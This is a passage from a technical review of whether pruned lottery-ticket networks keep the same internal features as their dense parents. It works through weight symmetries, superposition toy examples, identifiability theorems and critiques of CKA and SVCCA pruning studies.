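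The networks should also be equally accurate. In the *ReSi* tests on ResNet-18, pairs with larger gaps in accuracy tended to have lower CKA (a rank correlation of 0.36), even though the networks differed only in their seeds. For a winning ticket, the researcher can choose a sparsity at which it still matches the dense network's accuracy. Reinitialised tickets are usually less accurate than the dense network, so it may be fairer to compare them with a dense network stopped early at the same accuracy, although that network has also had less training. Equally accurate networks can still give different answers on individual inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, treats measures of outputs and measures of activations as complementary, partial views.

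Finally, similarity is a correlation, and a network can represent a property without using it. Interventions test for use by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. Raghu and colleagues restricted a 512-unit layer to the 25 directions it shared most strongly with a second network, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed nearly the same without retraining. The shared directions were therefore enough for the task, which their correlation alone could not show. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a single feature in a dense network and its ticket. If removing the direction for fur makes the dense network mistake cats for other animals, removing the matching direction should cause similar mistakes in the ticket. If the ticket's answers do not change, it represents fur but does not depend on it in the same way.

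## Why equal behaviour does not fix the features

Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, and some of them produce very different hidden layers. A pruning mask rules out most of these settings, so a retrained sparse network may resemble the dense network it was pruned from partly because few alternatives remained.

### Changes that leave the function intact

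Swapping two units in a hidden layer swaps two rows of its incoming weights W₁ and the matching two columns of its outgoing weights W₂. The next layer receives the same sums, so the outputs stay the same. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, use this swap to explain why a network's behaviour doesn't determine its exact weights. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings.

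Units can also change scale if they are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α multiplies its activation by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. The network's function stays the same, but its weights can rank differently by size, so magnitude pruning could choose a different mask.

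The weights around a layer without a non-linear function can change in many more ways without changing the network's output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. Q can rotate or stretch the layer's activations, or mix all its units together.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists further changes of this kind. The table adds what happens to each change when a mask holds some weights at zero.

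| Change that preserves the function | With a fixed mask |
|---|---|
| Reordering units | possible only between units with the same connections |
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | always possible, because zero times any number is zero |
| Changing the basis of a linear layer | mostly impossible, because mixing units fills in weights that must stay at zero |
| Copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies | possible only if a spare unit has the connections it needs |
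| Giving any incoming weights to a unit with no outgoing weights | possible within the connections that remain |
| Changing the weights from pixels that are black in every image | possible only for connections that remain |

Machine learning researchers call a layer's basis "privileged" if something in the network distinguishes individual units from other directions in the layer's activation space. A ReLU does this, and by the reasoning in the table, a mask does too, even in a linear layer.

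Braun and colleagues showed that a network's hidden activations can change greatly without changing its answers. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, then changed its weights until its hidden activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a layer, but we could not rule it out from the network's answers alone.

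### Four features in two units

A small example makes it possible to check every step by hand. The input x has four features, x₁ to x₄, each between 0 and 1, and the network has to return them after passing them through only two hidden units:

h = Wx

f(x) = ReLU(Wᵀh) = ReLU(WᵀWx)

W has a row for each unit and a column for each feature. Consider two networks:

- Network A has rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), so its units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄.
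- Network B has rows (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), so its units compute x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with x₁ = 0.8. A's hidden activations are (0.8, 0), and multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8, 0, 0). The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which recovers the original input. B's hidden activations are also (0.8, 0), but multiplying by its Wᵀ gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), and the ReLU again recovers the input. The same is true for the other features, so both networks reconstruct the input exactly whenever only one feature is active.

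Their hidden layers nevertheless look quite different. With each feature active alone in turn at a value of 1, the activation matrices are:

| Active feature | A's hidden layer (X) | B's hidden layer (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Every column already has a mean of zero. YᵀX has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its squared entries add up to 4. XᵀX and YᵀY are both twice the identity matrix, so each has a Frobenius norm of √8. Linear CKA is therefore 4 / (√8 × √8) = 0.5.

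The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is also 0.5. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄ in both networks, so one correlation is 1. Adding the units gives x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ in A and x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ in B, and these sums are uncorrelated over the four inputs. Normalised Bures similarity and the best one-to-one pairing of units also give 0.5.

A and B thus both have a direction for each of the same four features, which meets level 4 on the scale of sameness. They fail level 3 because no linear map converts one hidden layer into the other. Each network needs the ReLU to recover its features, and a linear comparison leaves the ReLU out.

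The difference between the networks affects their outputs only when two features are active together. If features 1 and 2 both equal 1, they cancel in A's first unit, so A outputs zero. B stores them in separate units and returns both.

| Features active together, both at 1 | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | zero | correct |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | correct | zero |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | correct | correct |

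Each network gets four of the six pairs right, but the two networks disagree on four of the six. If each feature were active independently on 1% of inputs, the networks would disagree on only about 4 inputs in 10,000, which an ordinary test set could easily miss.

### The same function with different units

Now rotate A's hidden layer by 45 degrees. Its units become

(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄) / √2 and (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄) / √2

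The rotation cancels in WᵀW, so the new network gives the same output as A on every input, including those on which A fails. CKA and mean canonical correlation between the two hidden layers are both 1. But each rotated unit responds to all four features, while each unit in A responds to only two. The best pairing of units gives a correlation of only 0.71.

Someone inspecting individual units would describe these two networks differently, even though they are equivalent. A and B, by contrast, have similar units, each responding positively to one feature and negatively to another. But they group the features differently and fail on different inputs.

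Magnitude pruning can compress one network easily and damage another that computes the same function. Half of A's eight weights are already zero, so removing them does not change the output. In the rotated version, every weight is 0.71 or −0.71, and removing any one of them halves the output for a feature.

### What A's mask allows

Suppose we keep A's mask, which lets unit 1 connect only to features 1 and 2 and unit 2 only to features 3 and 4. Call unit 1's weights a and b, and unit 2's weights c and d. To return each feature correctly when it is active alone, the network needs a² = b² = c² = d² = 1. It also needs a and b to have opposite signs, because otherwise feature 1 would produce a false signal for feature 2. The same goes for c and d.

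Only four solutions meet these conditions, and they differ only in which units have their signs flipped. All four pair feature 1 with feature 2, as A does. B pairs feature 1 with feature 3, which is impossible under this mask because the two never share a unit. Rotating the hidden layer can't produce B's pairing, because the directions for features 1 and 3 stay at right angles under any rotation.

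A dense network with two hidden units can pair the four features in three ways, ignoring rotations and reflections: feature 1 with feature 2, 3, or 4. All three pairings work equally well on inputs with one active feature. A's mask allows only one of them.

The mask does not guarantee that training finds it. Suppose training shows the network one feature at a time and takes very small steps. If a and b start with the same sign, the squared error for features 1 and 2 together is

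1 + (1 − a² − b²)²

This never falls below 1, and the gradient never pushes either weight through zero, so the unit stays stuck. New random weights give both units the right combination of signs only one time in four. A reinitialised ticket with A's mask would usually fail at the task, but whenever it succeeded, it would have A's arrangement. A winning ticket would do better only if the weights it was rewound to already had suitable signs.

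There are 70 ways for a random mask to keep four of the eight weights, and only six of them allow a network that handles every single feature. Two of those six produce A's pairing, so a random sparse network that succeeded would match A's arrangement a third of the time, assuming training succeeded equally often under all six.

If a ticket ends up with the same arrangement as its parent, it may have inherited the arrangement through its mask. That would not count as independent rediscovery, in which a network arrives at the same features without any information about them. A mask on a large network leaves far more freedom than four weights do, and experiments are needed to determine how much of the arrangement it fixes there.

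### Why networks store features this way

Networks A and B are small examples of superposition, since each represents four features in two dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks of almost the same form, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), to find out when superposition occurs. Their inputs were artificial features that were usually zero, and each feature's importance determined how much errors on it counted.

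In a network without the ReLU, the error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second measures interference, which arises when features share directions and disturb each other. In a linear network, interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains, so the network stores as many of the most important features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest.

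A ReLU at the output reduces interference between features by removing negative signals. An active feature then disturbs an inactive one only when wᵢ · wⱼ is positive. Two features in opposite directions cause error only when both are active, which happens less often the rarer they are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, they stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon.

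The best error a network can reach often leaves open which feature goes where. If the features are independent and equally important, exchanging any two of them costs nothing. The number of ways to arrange 2m features in opposite pairs in m dimensions is

(2m)! / (2ᵐ · m!)

Four features in two dimensions can be paired in the three ways above. Ten features in five dimensions can be paired in 945 ways, and 20 features in 10 dimensions in about 655 million. Where the layer has no privileged basis, each of these arrangements can also rotate freely.

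Real features are correlated, and these correlations can make some arrangements better than others. When Elhage and colleagues stored two pairs of features in two dimensions, features that always occurred together ended up at right angles, and features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. In the four-feature example, B would be better than A for data in which features 1 and 2 often appear together, because A loses both when they do. Two networks could then learn the same arrangement because it suits the data, without sharing a mask or starting weights.

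Training does not always find the best arrangement. In the experiments with two dimensions, gradient descent had trouble moving between geometric arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the best result. A rewound ticket could therefore keep an arrangement that began to form early in dense training, even if another would have suited its mask better. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their findings carries over to real networks.

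### How arrangements lower similarity scores

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether different arrangements of the same features make networks look less alike than they are. In their simple case, a unit in one network represents a single feature, while the matching unit in the other combines n features equally. The correlation between the two units is then 1/√n. With three features per combined unit, it is 0.58, even if the networks represent exactly the same features.

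Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different seeds to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair arranged the features they both represented well so differently that almost every unit's best match in the other network correlated with it below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched latents instead of units. The matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-unit networks had few features in common.

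Results on real image classifiers were mixed. Longon and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained from different seeds, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. Matching latents instead of units raised the score in both transformer layers they tested and in a late ResNet-50 layer, but lowered it in a middle ResNet-50 layer. They suggest, but did not test, that the middle layer has simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh any benefit. With linear regression, which allows any linear map, comparing latents instead of units lowered the score everywhere except in the 32-unit toy networks. They could not observe how the real networks arrange their features, and they accept that an autoencoder might build new representations instead of recovering existing ones.

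Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived what linear CKA measures in this situation. Suppose two networks store the same features with matrices W_A and W_B, and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance. With many inputs, CKA approaches

tr(G_A G_B) / √(tr(G_A²) · tr(G_B²)), with G = WᵀW

This formula depends only on which features overlap in each network and by how much, not on the features themselves. For networks A and B, it gives 4 / √(8 × 8) = 0.5, as before.

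If the two matrices are random and independent, with m units and n features, the expected CKA score is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 units would score about 0.09. Liu and colleagues also found in simulations that two networks with identical features can score lower than two that share only some of them, if the first pair stores its features in fewer units. A lower CKA score therefore does not always mean fewer shared features.

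The simulations also tested whether the missing similarity comes back once the features are recovered. With autoencoders trained on the true features, a regression score stayed near 1 as long as there were enough units to make recovery possible. Autoencoders trained only on the activations scored somewhat lower, but still much higher than a direct comparison of the activations.

Liu and colleagues then compared pairs of pretrained vision networks. In most cases, one network's latents predicted the other's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the autoencoders were trained partly to reconstruct one network's activations from the other's latents, which may explain some of the improvement.

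A ticket's arrangement depends on its parent's. In the four-feature example, A and a successful ticket with A's mask have a CKA of 1, while A and B, which could be two dense networks from different seeds, have a CKA of 0.5, even though all three represent the same four features. A ticket that beats the seed baseline may therefore have kept its parent's arrangement without keeping more of its parent's features than a second dense network would learn. Comparing recovered features as well as activations can help distinguish a shared arrangement from shared features, although sparse autoencoders are unstable.

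### When the function does fix the representation

Under some conditions, a network's function determines its hidden layer, at least up to a rotation or a linear map. The question is whether those conditions still hold after pruning.

Braun and colleagues worked out the case of two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x, trained to minimise squared error. They assume that the loss is convex and differentiable, and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. Every local minimum is then a global one. (The four-feature networks fall outside this theory because they have a ReLU and squeeze four features into two units.)

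Write the best linear fit to the data as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where S is diagonal and the columns of U and V are orthonormal. If the network only has to fit the data, the part of W₁ that matters for the task can be Q√S Vᵀ for any matrix Q with independent columns. W₁ can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, provided that W₂ cancels it. The hidden layer is then almost free. Among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, however, Q must have orthonormal columns. In that case

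W₁ᵀW₁ = VSVᵀ

is the same for every solution, so the hidden layer is fixed up to rotation and reflection and any two such networks have a CKA of 1.

The solutions that best withstand random noise in the weights also have a fixed representation, although it can differ from the one with the smallest weights. Neither low error on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs fixes the representation. Similarly, Braun and colleagues found that versions of ReLU networks trained on MNIST with rescaled, duplicated or unused units computed the same function as the original but lost accuracy faster when noise disturbed their weights. Training methods that keep weights small may therefore help explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other.

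A mask can break this result even when the network still computes the right function. Consider two inputs, two hidden units, and the target y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₂. A mask limits each hidden unit to one input, and the second layer keeps all its weights. The smallest weights under this mask and the smallest weights without it give

- masked: W₁ᵀW₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1.41)
- dense: W₁ᵀW₁ has rows (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 1.34)

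Both networks compute the target function exactly, and each has the smallest weights its connections allow. But the dense network represents the two inputs in overlapping directions, while the masked network represents them in perpendicular ones. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the CKA between the two networks' representations is 0.93.

Roeder and colleagues proved a result for non-linear networks that choose among several answers. It covers image classifiers and language models whose probability for answer y given input x is

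p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's representation, with M dimensions, and g(y) is a vector of output weights for each answer. If two networks give the same probabilities for every input, then for any answers a and b

f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b))

where the primes on f′ and g′ mark the second network. If there are M such differences that are linearly independent in both networks, these equations can be solved for f′(x), which turns out to be Af(x) for some invertible matrix A. This guarantees level 3 in the last hidden layer.

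The proof needs at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the number of dimensions in the last hidden layer. Language models usually meet this condition, with tens of thousands of possible tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, but most classifiers in lottery ticket research do not. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions in its last hidden layer and 1,000 ImageNet classes. LeNet-300-100 has 100 dimensions and 10 classes, so equal outputs fix at most nine directions and leave the other 91 free. This is consistent with the roughly 10 shared directions that Kornblith and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 networks, which also have 10 classes.

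A retrained network also never matches its parent's probabilities exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a close match does not guarantee similar representations. They measured the difference in outputs by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. They start with a network whose output vectors g(y) all have the same length, then rearrange these vectors among the classes and move each input's representation along with its class. This changes which classes are neighbours, so the original and new representations are not related by a linear map.

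Making the output vectors longer leads both networks to give nearly all the probability for an input to the same class, so differences among the other classes hardly affect the KL divergence. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001. Two networks can therefore come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated representations.

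They found a milder version of this in practice. Two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with only two dimensions in the last hidden layer, had nearly equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the networks was 0.55. This supports the idea that networks with similar performance can order their classes differently, but it does not illustrate the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was above 1.1. The last hidden layer was also unusually small.

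Nielsen and colleagues propose a stricter distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so that unlikely answers count too. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), and the CIFAR-10 networks were not that close. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

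None of these three papers deals with masks in its main results. The verdicts in the table below follow from the structure of the proofs.

| Result | Assumption | With a fixed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | convex, differentiable loss | holds, because the mask does not change how the loss depends on the outputs |
| Braun and colleagues | hidden layer wide enough | can fail if pruning disconnects whole units |
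| Braun and colleagues | each weight can take any value | fails |
| Roeder and colleagues | probabilities come from f(x) · g(y) | holds |
| Roeder and colleagues | equal probabilities on every input | can hold, but retraining is unlikely to achieve it exactly |
| Roeder and colleagues | M independent differences between output vectors | can fail if the mask cuts a last-layer unit off from every output |
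| Nielsen and colleagues | small distance between log-probabilities, with enough independent output vectors | the theorem still applies, but researchers have to measure the distance for each pair of networks |

Roeder and colleagues' theorem holds up better under pruning than Braun and colleagues' because it depends only on the last layer and the outputs, not on the connections before them. For the same reason, it doesn't cover earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to intermediate layers as an open problem. Detectors for curves, fur or wheels would normally be in those layers, so even a perfect match between the pruned and dense networks' outputs would not show whether the pruned network has them.

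## Activation similarity in pruned image classifiers

In 2020, two groups compared pruned image classifiers with their dense originals layer by layer. Both found middle layers that looked very different from the dense network's, but neither checked how different a second dense network's middle layers would have looked.

### A mask with new starting weights

In *Is Pruning Compression?*, Blakeney, Yan and Zong (2020) asked whether a pruned network keeps the representations of the original. They trained ResNet-34, VGG-16 and a small network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They then removed between 30% and 90% of the weights in a single pass, at the same rate in every layer except the last, which they left dense.

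At each sparsity they trained three networks. One continued from its trained weights, one was a reinitialised ticket, and one was a random sparse network. The last two trained for as many epochs as the dense original. On CIFAR-10, where the dense ResNet-34 scored 92.6%, the accuracies were:

| Sparsity | Trained weights kept | Reinitialised ticket | Random sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.4% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
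| 60% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 87.2% | 88.4% | 87.2% |

The researchers used SVCCA to compare each layer with the same layer of the dense original on the same images. Median similarity was below 50% at every sparsity for both reinitialised tickets and random sparse networks, and the two conditions hardly differed. ResNet-34 networks that were pruned gradually, with the remaining weights keeping their trained values, stayed fairly similar to the original at moderate sparsity but became less similar as more weights were removed.

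Blakeney and colleagues concluded that the pruning mask carries no valuable information about the original network, because it did no better than a random mask and the reinitialised tickets became less similar to the original as sparsity rose. They argued that an informative mask should have made the tickets more similar.

### Does the mask really carry no information?

The low scores alone do not support this conclusion. A reinitialised ticket starts from new random weights, so it would probably differ from the original even without a mask. Blakeney and colleagues compared every sparse network with one dense original but never compared two dense networks trained from different seeds, so they had no baseline for the effect of the seed alone.

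Their own results suggest that it would have been low. At 30% sparsity, a reinitialised ResNet-34 is nearly a second dense network trained from a new seed. Its accuracy was within half a point of the original's, but its median similarity was already below 50%. Wang and colleagues also reported in 2018 that the same convolutional layer in networks with different starting weights spans surprisingly different spaces, and Kornblith and colleagues found that SVCCA could hardly match corresponding layers across seeds.

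The argument from rising sparsity is also weak. Between 30% and 90% sparsity, the reinitialised tickets lost almost four points of accuracy. Networks that learn a task less well tend to have less similar representations, and this effect could outweigh any similarity the mask adds.

The comparison with random masks is better evidence. Both kinds of network start from new weights and have the same sparsity, so they differ only in which connections remain, and no seed baseline is necessary. If the mask had strongly pushed ResNet-34 towards its parent's representations, the reinitialised tickets should have scored higher than the random networks.

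Even so, the test was narrow. Both masks kept the same share of weights in each layer, so it could not show whether the distribution of weights across layers matters, which a mask also records when pruning ranks all weights together. SVCCA could also miss a modest gain in similarity. Adnan and colleagues found that a mask can hold information that doesn't help new starting weights until the mask is rearranged to match the new network's units. The result therefore shows only that plain reinitialisation did not bring ResNet-34 measurably closer to its parent, not that the mask is uninformative.

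Any information in a mask is probably specific to the trained network it came from. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) pruned small convolutional networks and a ResNet-18 five times from each of five sets of starting weights, letting the randomness of training vary. Masks from the same starting weights overlapped barely more than random masks of the same size. When they fixed part of the randomness, the overlap rose above chance. The starting weights and the task therefore do not determine most of the mask, and a mask's effect on features is best measured against the trained network it came from, as Blakeney and colleagues did.

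### An undertrained original

The similarity results for reinitialised and random networks cover only ResNet-34. VGG-16 did no better than random guessing in both conditions once sparsity reached 60%, although it scored 88.2% on CIFAR-10 when it kept its trained weights. Changing the learning rate and the dropout layers did not help. However, Frankle and colleagues trained VGG-16 to full accuracy under random masks at more than 80% sparsity, so the failure seems to come from how Blakeney and colleagues trained the network rather than from a lack of weights.

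The dense VGG-16 that Blakeney and colleagues used had probably not finished learning CIFAR-100. It scored only 56.7%, while the networks made from it by gradual pruning and retraining, which had trained for much longer, scored 63.0% at 60% sparsity and 63.4% at 90%. Blakeney and colleagues found that the middle layers changed more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but some of that change may be learning that would also have occurred in a dense network with more training.

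Blakeney and colleagues followed a ResNet with 90% sparsity as it retrained, comparing each layer with its state just after pruning. The layers near the output changed fastest and settled first. Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite order in networks trained from scratch, where the early layers settled first. Blakeney and colleagues suggest that a pruned network has to repair its later layers before the others. If so, retraining from kept weights is a different process from training from scratch, and a pruned network's similarity to the dense one after retraining doesn't predict how similar it would be if trained from scratch.

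### Four measures on the same networks

In the comparison of similarity metrics described earlier, Ansuini and colleagues pruned much further. They used VGG16 and a small, fast-training ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a smaller VGG network on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Each round of pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights, ranked across all layers, and after 20 rounds about 1.5% were left. They repeated the pruning 20 times for VGG16 and five times for the others, always from the same dense network, and averaged the scores.

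Both CIFAR-10 networks stayed close to their dense accuracy even at the highest sparsity. On SVHN, accuracy fell as pruning went on. The lowest average scores for the CIFAR-10 networks, over all layers and rounds, were roughly:

| Network | SVCCA | PWCCA | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| ResNet | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Where the networks differed most also depended on the similarity measure. In VGG16, SVCCA and PWCCA scores were high at both ends of the network and lowest around the third of five convolutional blocks. NBS had a shallower minimum two or three layers later, and CKA declined gradually towards the output.

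### Why the measures disagree

The most likely reason is that the measures weight weak directions differently. Suppose a layer in each network has 100 uncorrelated directions. Thirty strong directions, each with a variance of 10, are identical in the two networks. The other 70 each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the networks.

- SVCCA discards three weak directions in each layer and counts the rest equally, which gives 30/97, or 0.31.
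- CKA, which the strong directions dominate, gives 0.98.
- NBS gives 0.81.

VGG16's middle layers show the same order, with SVCCA lowest, NBS higher and CKA generally highest. We would expect this if the pruned network kept the dense network's strongest directions and replaced many weaker ones. PWCCA fits this explanation less well. It gives strong directions more weight, and in the example it would be about 0.58 if each unit carried one direction, but on VGG16 it fell as low as SVCCA. It also includes the very weak directions that SVCCA discards, which may have lowered its score.

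The order reverses at VGG16's output, where SVCCA stayed above 0.9 while CKA levelled off at about 0.79 once 16% of the weights were left. The output layer has only ten units, one per class, and any two accurate classifiers must largely agree about them. But if pruning made the network more confident about some classes than others, that would lower CKA without lowering SVCCA. Ansuini and colleagues suspect a change of this kind. When they compared the outputs class by class, without allowing any rotation, similarity at high sparsity fell to about 0.8.

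Some of the disagreement may come from how the data was arranged. SVCCA and PWCCA were given one row for each position in each image, while CKA and NBS were given one row per image, with a column for each position in each channel. The second arrangement gives VGG16's first layers 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 columns for only 5,000 images, which can raise CKA between unrelated layers. For two unrelated noise matrices with n rows and p columns, linear CKA is about p/(p + n), or 0.93 here. Real activations vary in far fewer directions, so the baseline for unrelated layers is much lower, but a CKA of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing that baseline.

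With the single-row arrangement, CKA also ignores rotations that mix different positions in the image. Ansuini and colleagues point out that a convolutional layer's channels can be reordered without changing the network's function, but its positions cannot. CKA can therefore treat two layers as equivalent even when reordering their channels would not make them match.

### Kept weights and rewound weights

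Ansuini and colleagues used learning-rate rewinding, so these networks are pruning solutions rather than winning tickets. The networks' high CKA scores suggest that pruning preserved the dense network's main activation directions, but they don't suggest that a sparse network would learn those directions again.

An earlier study by the same group, *On the Similarity between Hidden Layers* (Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to testing that. After every pruning round, the researchers reset the surviving weights to their values at the third epoch, so the final networks had relearned almost everything under the mask. They trained five networks on two, four, six, eight and all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and compared pruned and dense layers with SVCCA on 5,000 training images.

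With two or four classes, similarity fell steadily from the input to the output, and it fell further with each round of pruning. With six or more, it started high, was lowest around the third convolutional block, and rose sharply at the fully connected layer near the output. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that this layer acts as a pivot, bringing different intermediate representations back to a common one. A simpler explanation is that a layer so close to the output mostly represents the classes, which any two accurate networks have to separate.

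The difference in results between the easy and hard tasks is difficult to interpret because the networks also differed. The two-class network had two convolutional layers of 16 channels and kept about 12% of its convolutional weights after 20 rounds. The ten-class network had eight convolutional layers of up to 512 channels and kept about 1%.

The later study found a similar U-shaped SVCCA curve in networks that had kept their trained weights. Ansuini and colleagues inferred that the two ways of retraining affect representations similarly. This is plausible for SVCCA, although the studies also used different architectures and optimisers. It may not be true for CKA, which the earlier study did not measure. The most encouraging similarity scores therefore come from networks that kept their trained weights and did not have to relearn their features.

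### The missing baseline

Neither study by Ansuini and colleagues includes a seed baseline. In the earlier one, they repeated the pruning 20 times with different optimiser seeds and argued that the consistent results ruled out randomness in training as the sole cause. But they started all 20 runs from the same dense network and compared every pruned network with it. Repeating the runs gives a more reliable average, but it does not show what the average would be without pruning. If two unpruned runs from the same third-epoch weights typically scored 0.5 in a middle layer, 20 pruned runs could average 0.5 even if pruning had no effect.

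On the harder tasks, activation similarity dropped even after light pruning and then changed relatively little from round to round. A network that has lost 20% of its weights is still close to dense, so much of the early drop may come from retraining with a new data order. A second dense run from the third-epoch weights would show how much.

For the networks that kept their trained weights, the right control is instead a dense network trained for the same 20 rounds without pruning. Each round repeated the full training schedule, 160 epochs for VGG16, so the most heavily pruned VGG16 had trained for 3,200 epochs more than the dense network. Similarity to the original network fell as pruning went on, but the extra training increased at the same time and could have contributed to the fall.

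### Transformers and language models

Movva and Zhao (2020), in *Dissecting Lottery Ticket Transformers*, made a similar comparison using a network that translates English into German. They pruned 20% of the weights per round, except those that represent individual words, and retrained with learning-rate rewinding to the halfway point of training. At 66% sparsity, translation quality was more than 99% of the dense network's.

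They compared the dense network with a version at about 70% sparsity on 3,000 sentences. For 99.8% of units, the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of the sparse network was the one in the same position. The correlations were lower in later layers, averaging 0.82 in the first layer of the decoder (the part that produces the translation) and 0.71 in the sixth. All the units had changed somewhat, instead of some staying the same while others took on new roles.

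This is weaker evidence for the same features in the same units than it appears, because the sparse network inherited its trained weights, and units that start with their old weights are unlikely to change places. Movva and Zhao also found that some information disappeared before translation quality fell. From about 57% sparsity, simple classifiers trained on the activations became worse at judging the role of a preposition and at telling which words refer to the same thing. More complex classifiers could not recover the loss.

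Two studies from 2026 used newer models, but neither retrained them after pruning. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) removed the smallest weights from several convolutional networks and vision transformers and compared each pruned network with its unpruned version. CKA often stayed above 0.8 at 40% sparsity, while accuracy fell much more steeply, especially in the vision transformers. A network can therefore score above 0.8 despite serious damage, so the CKA of 0.75 or more in Ansuini and colleagues' networks is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems.

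In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three language models with one to two billion weights each, either by weight size or with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input. They trained sparse autoencoders on the dense and pruned models and counted the latents that were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At 30% sparsity, 67% of the latents in Gemma 3 1B had a match after Wanda and 52% after pruning by size.

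Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds shared only about 3% of their latents, and Borobia and colleagues take the large gap between this figure and the overlap for dense and pruned models as proof that their scores reflect pruning. But the autoencoders for the dense and pruned models shared a seed, which can inflate the overlap. The shared seed might also explain their most surprising finding, that rarely active latents survived best. In Gemma 3 with the smallest 30% of weights removed, 76% of the least active fifth of latents had a match, compared with only 15% of the most active fifth. Rarely active latents get few updates in training, so they could stay close to the starting directions that both autoencoders share. Comparing dense and pruned models with autoencoders trained from different seeds would test this.

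Another of their experiments avoids the problem by applying one existing autoencoder, trained on the dense Gemma 3, to the pruned versions. The autoencoder failed to reproduce 1.1% of the variance in the dense model's activations, and 2.4% after Wanda had removed half of the weights. The same pruning raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64 to about 34,000. As with CKA, the overall shape of the activations survived even though the model could barely predict text.

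The table lists these comparisons by starting condition.

| Study | Starting condition | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blakeney and colleagues | reinitialised ticket | SVCCA | random masks, no second dense network | median below 0.5 |
| Blakeney and colleagues | random sparse network | SVCCA | no second dense network | median below 0.5 |
| Ansuini and colleagues, earlier study | weights rewound to epoch 3 | SVCCA | none | lowest in the middle layers on harder tasks |
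| Ansuini and colleagues, later study | trained weights kept | SVCCA, PWCCA, CKA, NBS | none | VGG16 minimum from 0.32 (PWCCA) to 0.75 (CKA) |
| Movva and Zhao | trained weights kept | unit correlation, CKA | no second dense network | same unit matches best 99.8% of the time |
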